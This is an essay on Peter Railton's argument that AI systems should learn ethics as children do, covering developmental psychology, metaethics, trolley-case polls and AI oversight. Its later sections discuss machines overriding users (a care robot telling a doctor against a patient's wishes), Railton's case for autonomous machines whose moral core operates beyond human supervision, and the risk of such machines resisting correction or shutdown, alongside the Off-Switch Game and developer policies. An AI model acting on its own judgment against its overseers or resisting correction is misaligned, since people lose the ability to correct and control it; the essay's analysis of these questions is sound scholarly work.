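# Peter Railton on ethical learning in natural and artificial agents

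## Railton's case for learning over programmed ethics

Peter Railton is a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan who works mainly on the nature of value and moral knowledge. Since the mid-2010s he has also argued that artificial systems could become sensitive to ethics much as children do, by learning from experience and from life with others. He thinks this is more promising than writing moral rules into machines or making them copy what people want. He claims no engineering skill, and he opened the second of his Oxford lectures on the subject by telling his audience that they were entering an "expertise free zone".

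Railton spoke about ethical learning at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI in 2016. His fullest written account is the book chapter *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020), which draws mostly on developmental psychology. That August, he was interviewed for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, in *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (Perry, 2020). He gave three Uehiro Lectures, part of an Oxford series in practical ethics, in May 2022. Many lecturers in the series have turned their talks into books, but in August 2026 the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures* page still gave no title or date for a book by Railton.

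Railton gave his most recent lecture on the subject, *Living with Artificial Agents*, at the University of Delaware on 13 March 2026. In the abstract, he observes that developers are trying to get past the limits of language models (systems trained to predict text) by letting AI perceive its surroundings and act on goals. Such agents might escape human control, so he wants concern for safety and ethics to help guide them from within.

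### Apt responsiveness

Machines already drive cars, help to care for people at home and screen job applicants. Few people would give such work to a person with no ethical sense. Railton asks how a machine could acquire an ethical sense and whether it could be part of the core of the machine's intelligence. The second question matters to him because if an ethical sense were added to a finished intelligence, somebody could remove it without reducing the machine's abilities.

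His target is apt responsiveness: a dependable ability to notice the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. (He uses "ethical" and "moral" almost interchangeably.)

Railton listed the marks of such a feature in the second Uehiro lecture. It is not parochial or egocentric, so it cannot rest on something special about the agent. Parents may still favour their own children, since every parent has the same permission. It is general, and it depends on non-evaluative facts, so two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some such fact, like who got hurt. It is linked to motivation, so an agent that registers a harm but stays indifferent has missed part of it. Its importance is not merely instrumental and does not come from an authority or the threat of a penalty.

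Railton pointed out that good evidence for a scientific claim has most of these marks too. What makes a feature moral is its subject matter, which he defines permissively as harms, benefits, fairness, respect "and so on". The distinction between moral and other features therefore depends heavily on this list, which he takes from what most ethical theories have in common.

Railton thinks none of this requires consciousness or full moral agency. In the first lecture, Railton (2022) asked only for functional competence. He compared this to how people expect a conversational program to follow a speaker's intentions, reply to the point and correct itself, but don't require it to understand language as a person does. An agent, in the engineering sense he borrows, has something like goals (a function that assigns values to outcomes) and something like beliefs (probabilities). It can simulate possible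 actions, choose one, check the result and adjust. This definition does not include feelings. In an Oxford interview with Devolder (2022), he said that concern "does not have to mean caring with a warm heart" and could mean giving some weight to another agent's value function when deciding what to do.

The chapter offers governments and companies as precedents, since they keep contracts and hold themselves to norms without a unified mind or any emotions. But a company consists of people who do have feelings, and some of its decency may come from theirs, which weakens the comparison. Railton told Perry that artificial systems could acquire emotions, and that the emotional system in humans and other animals plays a pivotal part in resisting manipulation. So his claim is that a machine can start to be aptly responsive without feelings. Something with the same function might still make it harder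 to manipulate.

### Against written rules and copied preferences

Railton argues that nobody could follow the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If a household robot lets its owner drive into traffic, the owner might crash, but locking the door to prevent this is also a harm. Medicine that helps some patients harms others. Railton argues that better wording would not help, because following any principle takes abilities that the principle does not supply. A machine has to recognise the situations the principle covers, work out what it requires there, think of possible actions, compare them, carry one out and learn from the result. He compares this to being given an excellent grammar of Finnish, which would not enable him to use the language in any meaningful way.

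Railton adds that there are no agreed principles to install. Even if philosophers settled their disputes, someone would still have to judge what counts as a harm in a given case, how large it is, and when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. A longer list of more modest rules has another problem, which Railton takes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross described everyday duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, each of which holds unless a weightier one opposes it. Railton thinks this is perhaps the theory closest to common sense in Western societies. But the duties do conflict, and Ross held that no strict rule determines which is weightier, so people have to rely on intuition.

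Rules are not enough, but the Finnish example suggests they are still useful, because a fluent speaker can correct mistakes with a grammar book. Language models can now apply a rule written in ordinary English to a case its writer never imagined. They learned to do this through training, which fits Railton's view that understanding has to come first. This ability also leaves written principles a larger role than he gave them in 2020.

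The second approach Railton rejects has machines learn what people prefer and then serve those preferences. Those people might simply be whoever is nearby, such as the patient of a home health companion. In Railton's example, the patient shows signs of depression and does not want to take the prescribed medication. In the podcast, the patient is an elderly person who would rather the doctor did not hear about a worrying vital sign. A good companion must at least be able to assess whether such a preference serves the patient. A machine with no independence from its user would also serve malicious users, and Railton described such a machine to Perry as a "very willing" servant.

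Consulting everyone instead does not solve the problem. Railton imagines a machine that could query a vast database of moral opinion for a score, and compares this to an internet recommendation system. The machine would still need to decide which entry matched its situation. A more serious problem is that moral preferences need criticism, which a survey of them cannot provide. The average moral opinion of two or three hundred years ago was very different from today's, and most people think it was in some ways worse.

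A defender of preferences could reply in two ways. First, they could argue that the patient's refusal is itself ethically relevant, since Railton includes respect and consent in his own list of ethically relevant features, and that a machine that overrides sick people for their own good is worrying. Railton accepts that the machine "could get it wrong". Second, they could argue that the machine should serve *informed* preferences, what people would want if they knew the facts and had thought it over. Railton uses this notion when he discusses his hopes for his children, and his arguments against copying people's actual wishes do not apply to it.

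His own proposal is also vulnerable to bad opinion. He told Perry that when he was young, heterosexuals believed all kinds of things about gay people because they knew so few who were open about it; they were "operating on a bad dataset". A machine that learned from that society would have learned its prejudices. Railton admits that learning is no "magic solution" and asks for wider and less biased experience. That would help where prejudice comes from ignorance, but less where people knew their victims well and mistreated them anyway.

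### Chess, vision and language

Railton expects learning to do better than programming because of the history of AI. Programmers and chess experts spent fourteen years developing Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A grandmaster designed its openings, and the team adjusted the program between games. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second but barely won. Railton says IBM then dismantled it because it had no other use. AlphaZero, a later system from the company DeepMind, began with the rules of the game and a fairly generic learning method. It played against itself millions of times over a period of days, and the only feedback was which side had won. It rediscovered classical strategies and found new ones, and the same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi.

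Computer vision followed a similar course. Engineers spent thousands of working years describing by hand the features a machine could use to recognise objects, but neural networks that learned from large collections of images outperformed the hand-built systems. The networks' first layers learned to detect edges without being programmed to, and later layers learned to detect more complex shapes, in much the same order as the human visual cortex. Railton told Devolder that language systems written by experts also "kept stopping at a certain level", well short of human ability, until programs learned from large bodies of text.

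A learner forms an expectation, acts on it, compares it with the outcome and corrects itself. If the environment has stable features, and the learner has enough varied experience and enough capacity to represent what it meets, its expectations will approach the real statistics of that environment. The expectations of learners that begin with different assumptions will also converge. This is attractive for ethics because a machine would not have to start out with the right moral theory. A week later, Railton cautioned that any finite system has blind spots, and that starting assumptions fade only in the very long run, and then only with high probability.

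In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Kiener questions how much machine and human perception have in common. If a few pixels in a photograph of Railton are changed, too slightly for a person to notice, an image classifier may label it Mount Everest. A network can therefore match human judgments in ordinary cases and then unexpectedly differ from them. That would be a serious fault in a moral learner, because Railton wants such learners to be reliable in unfamiliar situations.

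The larger problem is that chess has, as Railton concedes, "a much clearer criterion of success" than social life. Breaking a promise produces no result as clear as a win or a loss. The best answer in his texts has several parts. Language has no final score either, and machines learned it by predicting what comes next. A machine that watches people could likewise test its predictions of what they will do and how they will react. In place of a score, he would give it a reward function with some social dispositions built in: a readiness to cooperate, a willingness to contribute to a group that benefits it, and some concern for how others fare and how they see it. He argues that these dispositions are not a moral code, since they also help people learn a language. In the podcast, he also points to solutions that leave every party better off, which all of them can endorse whatever else they disagree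 about.

This argument partly succeeds, because cooperation can succeed or fail and a machine can learn which it did. But a machine can predict what people do without knowing what they ought to do, just as a skilled con man can. Mutual benefit also doesn't settle how to divide the gains or what the parties owe to anyone outside the bargain. And before any learning starts, the designer has to make an ethical decision about how much weight the reward function gives to other people's interests. Railton can accept this, since he holds that all learning needs initial assumptions that experience can then revise. However, AlphaZero's definition of winning stayed fixed while it learned, so its success doesn't show that a machine can revise its goals through experience.

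### The metaethics behind the proposal

For learners to converge in ethics, as they can on the structure of an environment, ethics must also have some structure to find. Whether it does is a question for metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it. Railton thinks that there are moral truths, which makes him a realist, and that what makes them true is part of the natural world, which makes him a naturalist.

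Railton asked Perry to imagine a universe full of rocks. Nothing that happens there matters to the rocks, so nothing there is good or bad. If the universe also contains a creature that needs food or avoids pain, events can go better or worse for it. Railton therefore sees value as a relation between a creature and its circumstances that people can investigate. When he sat on a committee on animal research, he was moved by how much the veterinarians had learned about what matters to a rat: company, exercise, and the chance to build a nest. In his view, value depends on what matters to the creature and not on the bare sensation, which is why people can enjoy the burn of hot sauce. He also does not think consciousness is essential to value, though he calls this one position among many, and Perry disagreed.

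This view seemed to put him at odds with Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *On What Matters* and held that ethics goes beyond anything natural. By Railton's account, the two found that they agreed about the world. Both thought that pain is bad because of what it is like, and that nothing else is needed to make it bad. Railton accepted that the *concept* of badness can't be fully translated into scientific terms. He compares it to the concept of an organism in biology, which physics alone does not capture because an organism might consist of carbon or of silicon, yet biologists no longer believe in a special life force. Parfit had pictured Kantians, who ground morality in respect for persons, and utilitarians, who ground it in well-being, as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Railton suggested that this was also true of him and Parfit, and says that Parfit agreed.

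Parfit and Railton continued to disagree about how people come to know moral truths. Parfit believed, as Peter Singer does, that reason can grasp the basic ones without relying on experience. Railton thinks that people start with assumptions, such as that pain is bad, and improve them through experience and argument. This disagreement matters more for machines than the question they settled. If Parfit was right, a sufficiently rational system might work out ethics by thinking, whereas on Railton's view it needs experience of a world in which things matter to someone.

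He nevertheless maintains that a builder need not take his side. Kantians and utilitarians agree that morality is impartial and treats like cases alike, as do pragmatists such as John Dewey, who saw ethics as a way of solving human problems. Railton says that people designing a robot to understand its surroundings don't wait for statisticians to agree on the right theory of evidence. They want a robot whose conclusions would be roughly acceptable to all the main schools, and a moral learner should likewise "stay in the overlap". This is good advice for avoiding fanaticism, but it helps less in hard cases. When the home companion must decide whether to call the doctor, respect for the patient's refusal and concern for the patient's health favor opposite choices.

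Railton defends the view that there is moral knowledge for a machine to acquire, against sceptics who say there are only attitudes. He replies that their scepticism would apply equally to the physical world, since he cannot demonstrate that he knows anything about it without relying on knowledge, and that someone who starts as a sceptic in either field will remain one. Railton can still point to the ways people criticise evidence and to the science and technology that result. He argues that moral criticism deserves the same treatment, because people have working methods for assessing conduct, and these help them solve real problems in their lives and institutions.

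The parallel is not exact, because calling a social problem "solved" is already a value judgment, whereas whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on what engineers think of it. A sceptic can also agree that moral habits are useful while denying that they are true. This objection matters less to someone building a care robot, since a robot that notices pain and acts on it is worth having either way. It matters more later, when the machine starts to disagree with the people around it and they want to know whether it has seen something they missed.

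## How children learn to refuse a harmful rule, and whether machines should

Young children will raise a hand before they speak if a substitute teacher tells them to. Railton told Perry that children of three or four will refuse, however, if she tells them to jab a pencil into the child beside them whenever they want to speak. When asked why, they say it would harm the other child. They refuse even though nobody rewards them for it and the teacher may send them out of the room or send a note home. Railton values the example because the children accept that a teacher can make rules for her class, yet they judge this rule for themselves.

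The classroom example illustrates research by Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and other psychologists on how children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They tell a child a short story in which, for example, someone hits a classmate or calls the teacher by her first name. Then they ask whether this is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that more than 100 studies have found that preschool children are beginning to make genuine moral judgments. Three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even where teachers or parents permit it, "because it hurts", but they think calling a teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees.

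Smetana and colleagues (2012), whom Railton cites, interviewed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year. At the first interview the children already treated moral offences differently from breaches of convention, though only the older ones thought the moral offences deserved more punishment. Over the year they came to understand better that a moral offence is wrong whatever an authority says. Learning would produce this kind of growth, but so would a capacity that matures on its own schedule.

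Judging a story is also easier than defying a teacher who is in the room. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's orders to the end, giving what they believed were severe electric shocks. They presumably knew that hurting people is wrong, and many were visibly distressed. There is good evidence that small children can recognise a harmful order as wrong, but less evidence about how many would refuse it.

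### From curiosity to concern

Railton starts his explanation with curiosity. An infant has to notice patterns, form expectations from them, and feel uncomfortable when those expectations fail, even if nothing it wants is at stake. It also has to respond by paying closer attention rather than expecting less in future.

Curiosity would be useless without default trust, which means relying on one's faculties and on other people before having proof that they are reliable. An infant can't check its eyes and memory first, because any check would use them. And an infant who relied on people only after they had proved reliable would miss the experiences that could show whom to rely on. Railton compares default trust to cooperating on the first move of a game with a stranger. Later experience makes the trust more selective.

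An animal corrects its expectations when a reward surprises it. In his first Uehiro lecture, Railton described experiments in which researchers gave a macaque squirts of sweet juice and recorded dopamine neurons in its midbrain. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. Once a light regularly came on a second and a half before the juice, they fired at the light instead, and the juice, now fully expected, produced no extra firing. If the researchers then withheld the juice, the neurons went silent at the moment it was due. They were signalling the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got. In the simplest model of such learning, an animal that expects a reward V and receives r changes its expectation to V + α(r − V), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one surprise shifts the expectation.

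People are the most important things for an infant to predict. Railton reports that by nine months, infants can infer a person's goal from their actions. Between twelve and sixteen months, they connect means with ends and follow another person's attention. Infants may begin by using their own minds as a model for everyone else's, but this leads to wrong predictions whenever other people differ from them. Children gradually learn that others can have different desires, then different beliefs, and later that others can hold false beliefs and hide their feelings.

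This brings the child to what Railton considers the crucial step, non-egocentric representation, which is a model of the world that is not centered on the child's own position or interests. His evidence begins with rats. As a rat explores a box, some neurons fire only when it reaches a particular spot, while others fire at points spaced in a regular grid across the floor. Together they let the animal represent the space itself as well as its own place in it. Such a map lets a rat find a new route. The psychologist Karl Lashley observed long ago that rats that escaped from the start box of his maze ran diagonally across the top, straight to the food. They had never taken that route, so no reward could have taught it to them as a habit.

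Railton thinks infants map their social world in a similar way. A child in a car seat watches how adults treat one another and records who is competent, who is aggressive and who helps. The child then uses this to decide whom to learn from, even when the adults' behaviour did not affect the child. Chimpanzees also watch how others interact and form expectations about who is reliable. A map like this improves prediction, and it also has part of the form of a moral judgment, because it represents harm to a stranger as harm. A child with such a map can see that the pencil rule is bad for the neighbour.

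A person can recognize harm without caring about it. Railton cites research in which psychopaths show deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, which suggests that moral and general intelligence develop together. But he concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who presumably have good mental maps, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. Railton therefore also has to explain where concern for others comes from, and he finds its source in how readily toddlers help.

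His main evidence is an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006). They tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations in which an adult stranger had trouble achieving a goal. In one, he accidentally dropped a marker and could not reach it. In another, he bumped into closed cabinet doors while carrying a stack of magazines. Each task had a control version in which the adult did not need help, such as one where he threw the marker down on purpose. He looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, also looked at the child for the next ten, and then named the problem aloud. He never asked for help directly and gave no reward or praise. Twenty-two of the infants helped at least once. In six of the ten tasks, they helped significantly more often than in the control version. They gave 84% of their help in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them.

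The control versions show that the infants understood what the man was trying to do and acted on it, and were not simply fond of handing things to people. Toddlers who have completed a task with a partner also, without being told to, share what they gained. Railton said in his second lecture that children of one and a half or two will do this even when an adult has given them the whole reward. By three or four, in his account, they have enough understanding and concern to resist the teacher.

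### Learned or inborn

By 18 months, infants have watched people for a long time and their parents have probably thanked them for helping, so the experiment can't show whether helping is learned. Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees raised by humans, which helped when the person was reaching for something but not reliably in the other tasks. This suggests that some of the tendency to help is older than our species. Psychologists still disagree about how much morality infants have. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality* contrasts researchers who find moral judgment and altruistic motives around the first birthday with others, including its authors, who want more attention to how moral understanding changes with age.

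The best-known evidence for the inborn view is a study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007). Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet, the Climber, try and fail to climb a steep hill. A Helper bumped it up from below and a Hinderer bumped it down. When the researchers offered the infants both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the Helper. The researchers concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is innate. Railton relied on this line of research in his first lecture, saying that infants in their first year appear to have a "spontaneous preference for helping over hindering behaviour".

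In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, other researchers soon offered a simpler explanation. The Climber bounced happily after the Helper pushed it up, so infants might just like whichever character they associate with an attractive event. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the preference depended on the Climber's gaze, and that infants preferred the Helper when the Climber looked toward its goal, which made clear what it was trying to do. But researchers had trouble reproducing the findings. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to reproduce a related result, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice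 from Hamlin on their procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

The largest test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, came after Railton's lectures. Following a common plan, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment with 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, 567 of whom met the conditions for the analysis. About 49% of the infants who saw the Climber chose the Helper, which is what chance would produce. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an object with no face or goals, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

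This is strong evidence against the hill result, but it does not rule out every early preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found a preference in slightly older infants, using a different scene that involved a ball and measuring where the infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, but it is less like choosing a side than reaching is.

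Railton's claim about the first year depends on these studies, and he should now state it much more cautiously. The idea that infants map who is helpful also loses some support. The experiments on helping at 18 months and the interviews with three-year-olds do not depend on the hill study. In one way the failure suits him, since the original researchers took their result as a sign of innate morality, and he wants room for learning. But if concern for others appears later, adults have had longer to teach it, and Railton maintains that explicit teaching plays a small part. In *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, researchers compared how mothers respond to different kinds of misbehaviour. A sharp "no" when a toddler hits someone is a form of instruction, though hardly a lesson in ethics. The researchers' theory predicts that children whose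 parents react more distinctively to harm will learn sooner that harm is a special kind of wrong, but nobody had yet tested this with enough families.

Railton also makes a more general argument for learning. In his first lecture, he described an experiment in which researchers rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed a structure like that of the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to see with it. So a brain can take much of its structure from experience. This supports the view that children learn their maps of the social world, but gives less support to the view that they learn to care about the people in it. Railton himself treats curiosity, default trust and a readiness to cooperate as starting points for learning. The evidence most plausibly suggests that children start with some social motives and learn what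 to do with them. A machine that learned only by watching people could acquire the maps, but it would still need the social dispositions that Railton wants to build into its reward function.

This learning also has what Railton calls a "dark side". As infants become more socially sophisticated, they come to prefer what is familiar and, somewhat later, people they see as members of their own group. Railton doubts that this preference is innate, and he points to evidence that shared activities can reduce bias. In one supporting study he cites, by Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006), three-month-olds in Israel and Ethiopia looked longer at faces of their own race, but Ethiopian infants in Israel, who saw faces of both kinds every day, showed no preference. Wider experience can therefore change what children prefer, but the same learning process can produce both fairness and favouritism.

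### The home companion and the doctor

Railton wants machines to have some of the autonomy he sees in the child in the pencil example. In the home-care example he gave Perry, an elderly user wants to keep a worrying vital sign from the doctor, perhaps because the user dislikes having other people know or fears that the doctor will prescribe something unpleasant. A system with the child's abilities would model what the user wants and why. It would also represent the danger to the user's health as real, whether or not the user wanted to hear about it, and compare what is likely to happen if the doctor does or doesn't find out.

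Railton doesn't say what the system should decide, and the answer would depend on facts he leaves open. If the user fears a new prescription, the system could point out that patients can refuse one. If the user wants privacy, the conflict is harder to resolve. It also matters whether the reading suggests a heart attack or can wait until the next appointment, and whether the user is thinking clearly. A good nurse would usually try to persuade a patient before going behind their back.

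The pencil example helps only a little here. The children refuse to hurt somebody else, but a machine that calls the doctor over the user's objection acts against the wishes of the person it is trying to protect, which needs a much stronger justification. A closer match would be a case where the doctor asks whether the readings have been normal and the user has told the machine to say yes. The machine could refuse to lie without making any decision for the user.

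### Refusing an order and resisting correction

Railton wants machines to be autonomous mainly because obedient ones would be dangerous in malicious hands. He accepts that autonomy is also a threat, and calls its promise and threat "inextricable". But he thinks people can no longer choose between autonomous machines and safely controlled ones, because capable systems already exist and no central authority could control them all. The only defence he sees against malicious people with very intelligent machines is an alliance between well-meaning people and equally capable machines. Those machines would have to operate at speeds people can't follow, so he wants them to have a moral core that still works when nobody can supervise them.

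Perry objected that if a machine has learned its ethics badly, autonomy lets it act on its mistakes, and it may resist the people who try to correct it. When he asked how Railton would balance the possible benefits against a possible catastrophe, Railton began, "Wish I had an answer." He then repeated his warning about willing servants and said that nobody wants to raise a child who only takes orders. Earlier he had suggested a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral judgments from a person's, and the machine improves by learning from the result. His standard was that a machine acting on its own judgment should be at least as likely as people to get things right. The test wouldn't establish this, because a machine could pass by imitating human judgments, mistakes included, and would fail if it had seen something that people had missed.

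His comparison with children contains a better answer than the one he gave. An agent can refuse to do something harmful without also resisting correction. The children refuse to use the pencil, but they don't resist when the teacher sends them out, and adults can still question them, overrule them and teach them better. Most of what is attractive in the example depends only on the refusal. Accepting correction matters more for machines than for children, because a company can run the same model in millions of conversations at once, and if the model's conscience is mistaken, every copy will make the same mistake.

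Railton suggests a modest form of autonomy in which machines are somewhat uncertain about the goals people give them, so that they notice evidence of harm, pause and ask for advice. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a similar idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It does not know the action's value to the person, U, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action only when U is positive, then proposing it is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to leave the person in charge. But the result assumes that the person judges well, and U measures only what is good for that person. If the person wants to harm somebody else, the robot will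 help, which is the case that worries Railton.

Developers have since had to decide how much autonomy to allow. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

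Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to Railton in its general approach. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, although it keeps a short list of things Claude must never do. Claude may refuse a request it finds unethical, even one from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would. But it may not lie to the people responsible for overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape their control. Anthropic wants Claude to put this kind of safety above its broader ethical judgment when they conflict, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. The same concern is behind Perry's objection. Anthropic says it expects to allow Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The constitution also leans toward respecting choices that endanger only the person making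 them, so a home companion that followed it would be slower to overrule its user than Railton's example suggests.

Both companies have reason to be cautious, since nobody can yet verify that a model has learned good values. Anthropic's policy does more to address Railton's worry about willing servants, because it explicitly allows the model to refuse its own maker. Neither policy fully addresses his worry about malicious people, who can use machines trained to other standards. Well-behaved machines could help defend against those machines without resisting their own overseers, as long as the overseers can still understand what the defending machines are doing. Railton expects that overseers would lose that understanding if the contest were fast enough.

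## What trolley cases and language models show about moral intuition

Adults often judge an action as quickly as the children judged the pencil rule, and they may find it harder to say why. Railton calls these judgments intuitions. They come fast and feel compelling, but people have little insight into what produced them. He thinks intuitions draw on the models of people and situations that everyone starts to build in childhood. Part of his evidence comes from anonymous polls in his large ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. Students used wireless keypads to answer questions about runaway trolleys, and Railton could then show the class totals on a screen.

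Railton warns that these were "hardly controlled experiments" and that the results are only suggestive. The students were taking an ethics course, and seeing how their classmates had voted on one case could have influenced their answers to the next. But on the familiar cases, their answers followed the same pattern that other researchers have found many times.

### Five runaway trolleys

In each case a trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander acts, and acting will kill one other person.

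| Case | What the bystander can do | Should the bystander do it? | Trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Pull a lever that sends the trolley down a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% yes | Most say no change |
| Loop | Pull a lever that sends the trolley down a sidetrack that loops back to the main track; it stops only because it hits a large worker | About 80% yes | Most say no change |
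| Wave | Wave the five workers off the track, which also leads another worker to step onto it and die | 70–90% yes | Most say no change |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path | About 75% no | 70–80% say less trust, about 5% say more |
| Beckon | Beckon to a large man who can't see the trolley, so that he steps in front of it and stops it | 60–70% no | Nearly the same as Footbridge |

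Philosophers have puzzled over Switch and Footbridge since the 1970s because people judge them differently, although both trade one life for five. An early explanation was that pushing the man uses him as a mere means, whereas the worker in Switch dies as a side effect. Loop challenges this explanation because most people approve of it, even though the plan works only if the trolley hits the worker.

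Some psychologists, including Joshua Greene, then proposed that two mental processes compete. One is a quick emotional aversion to killing a man with one's own muscles. The other is a slower process of counting lives, which determines the verdict in Switch and Loop because the victim is further away and the killing is less direct. If that is right, the verdict on Footbridge may deserve little weight, since it is hard to see why using one's muscles should matter morally.

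Railton designed Beckon and Wave to probe this. Most students say the bystander in Beckon should not beckon, even though the man is some distance away and nobody touches him. Their objection can't be only to luring someone to his death with a gesture, because the bystander in Wave does that too and most students approve.

Aversion to physical force therefore doesn't fully explain people's reluctance to push, though it may have some effect. About 35% of Railton's students would beckon, compared with 25–30% who would push. In a 2009 paper that Railton cites, Greene and colleagues reported that force makes people more reluctant, but only when the agent intends the harm.

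The older explanation also fits these polls better than Railton suggests. The victim's body stops the trolley in Footbridge and Beckon, whereas in Switch and Wave the five would survive even if the other worker were not there. Loop is the only exception, and Railton mentions in a note that answers to it may depend on the order in which people hear the cases.

### What kind of person would do it

Railton's own explanation starts from the answers about trust. He suggests that his students are imagining themselves carrying out the action and asking how it would feel, whether they could see themselves doing it, what kind of person would do it, and whether they could face other people afterwards. He takes from Aristotle and David Hume the idea that people understand ethics mainly through traits of character. This would make sense for a learner who needs to predict others, because knowing that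 someone is ruthless helps to predict many of their actions.

He also asked the students how they would feel if they had acted and then visited the victim's family. Most expected regret and guilt in Switch, Loop and Wave, and some thought the family might understand. Most expected regret and shame in Footbridge and Beckon, with little or no hope of being understood. Railton interprets the shame as a sign that they thought others would see a defect in their character.

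Brain imaging gives this account some support. Reviews of many experiments have found that moral judgment relies heavily on the default network, a set of connected brain regions that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking. Railton's theory predicts that moral judgment would use general-purpose regions like these, whereas a theory of an inborn moral module would predict a specialised region. But the network does so many things that researchers can't tell from its activity whether someone is assessing an agent's character or just picturing the accident. Railton says it is too early for a definitive account.

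A more basic weakness of the trust answers is that they could simply follow from the students' moral verdicts. About three quarters of the students say it is wrong to push the man, and about three quarters would trust a roommate less for doing it, perhaps because they already think the act was wrong. The Beckon case is slightly better evidence for Railton, since distrust there seems to be slightly more common than disapproval. That suggests some students would distrust a person for doing what they think should be done.

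Railton concludes that his students may be "tracking something real" when they see people who would push as less trustworthy. He cites several studies, among them one by Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro, in which people who gave the "push" answer scored higher on average for psychopathic traits and indifference to harm, and lower for altruism and for taking other people's perspectives.

In the same note he cites a qualification by Paul Conway and colleagues (2018). A person might say "push" because they care a lot about saving the five or because harming the one man bothers them very little, and their answer to an ordinary trolley question doesn't show which. Conway's group used a method that adds dilemmas in which the harm does not produce the best result. Let *c* be how often someone rejects harm in those dilemmas, and *i* how often they reject it when it would do the most good. Researchers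 using the method estimate concern for the greater good as U = c − i, and reluctance to harm as D = i / (1 − U).

Suppose Anna rejects harm 90% of the time when it is pointless and 40% of the time when it would save more lives, which gives U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. Suppose Ben's figures are 40% and 30%, which gives U = 0.1 and D = 0.33. Both usually accept the sacrifice in a standard trolley case, but Anna is reluctant to hurt people and cares about saving more lives, while Ben doesn't much mind hurting people. Conway and colleagues found that antisocial traits went with low reluctance to harm, and that some people who accept the sacrifice do so out of real concern for the greater good. Railton's students may therefore be right about pushers on average but unfair to pushers like Anna.

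People's judgment of an act can also differ from their judgment of the person who does it. Railton cites "When It Takes a Bad Person to Do the Right Thing", a paper by Eric Uhlmann and colleagues. If that can happen, asking who would do something is a useful but fallible guide to what one should do.

Railton also polled his students on a self-driving car that carries one passenger and can swerve to spare five people on a crosswalk. Over several years, 70–80% of students consistently approved of a rule that makes the car swerve even if this kills a pedestrian on a side walkway. Approval of a rule that makes it swerve into a concrete wall, killing the passenger, rose from 35% to 65% over the same period. At first, the gap also closed within a single term as the class discussed the cases, whereas discussion barely changes answers about trolleys.

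Railton suggests that students first thought of the car as a kind of person and later as a problem of general rules, with no character to assess. Self-interest could explain the change just as well. Students can easily picture themselves in the passenger seat, and a class discussion would remind them that they are sometimes pedestrians. The case is also not a close match for Footbridge, because the passenger's death does not save anyone; the five would be just as safe if the car were empty.

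### Whether learned intuitions deserve trust

Railton argues that moral intuitions come from years of learning about people. He compares them to an experienced lawyer's correct hunch that a trial is going badly when it appears to be going well. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, accepts that sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers who use them in arguments must still give reasons to trust them.

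The lawyer example shows why this objection is serious. A lawyer eventually hears the verdict and, after enough trials, knows how good those hunches are, but nobody finds out whether it was right to push the man off the bridge. Learning improves a judgment when mistakes have consequences that the learner can detect, and a moral mistake may have no such consequences, particularly if the people it harms cannot complain.

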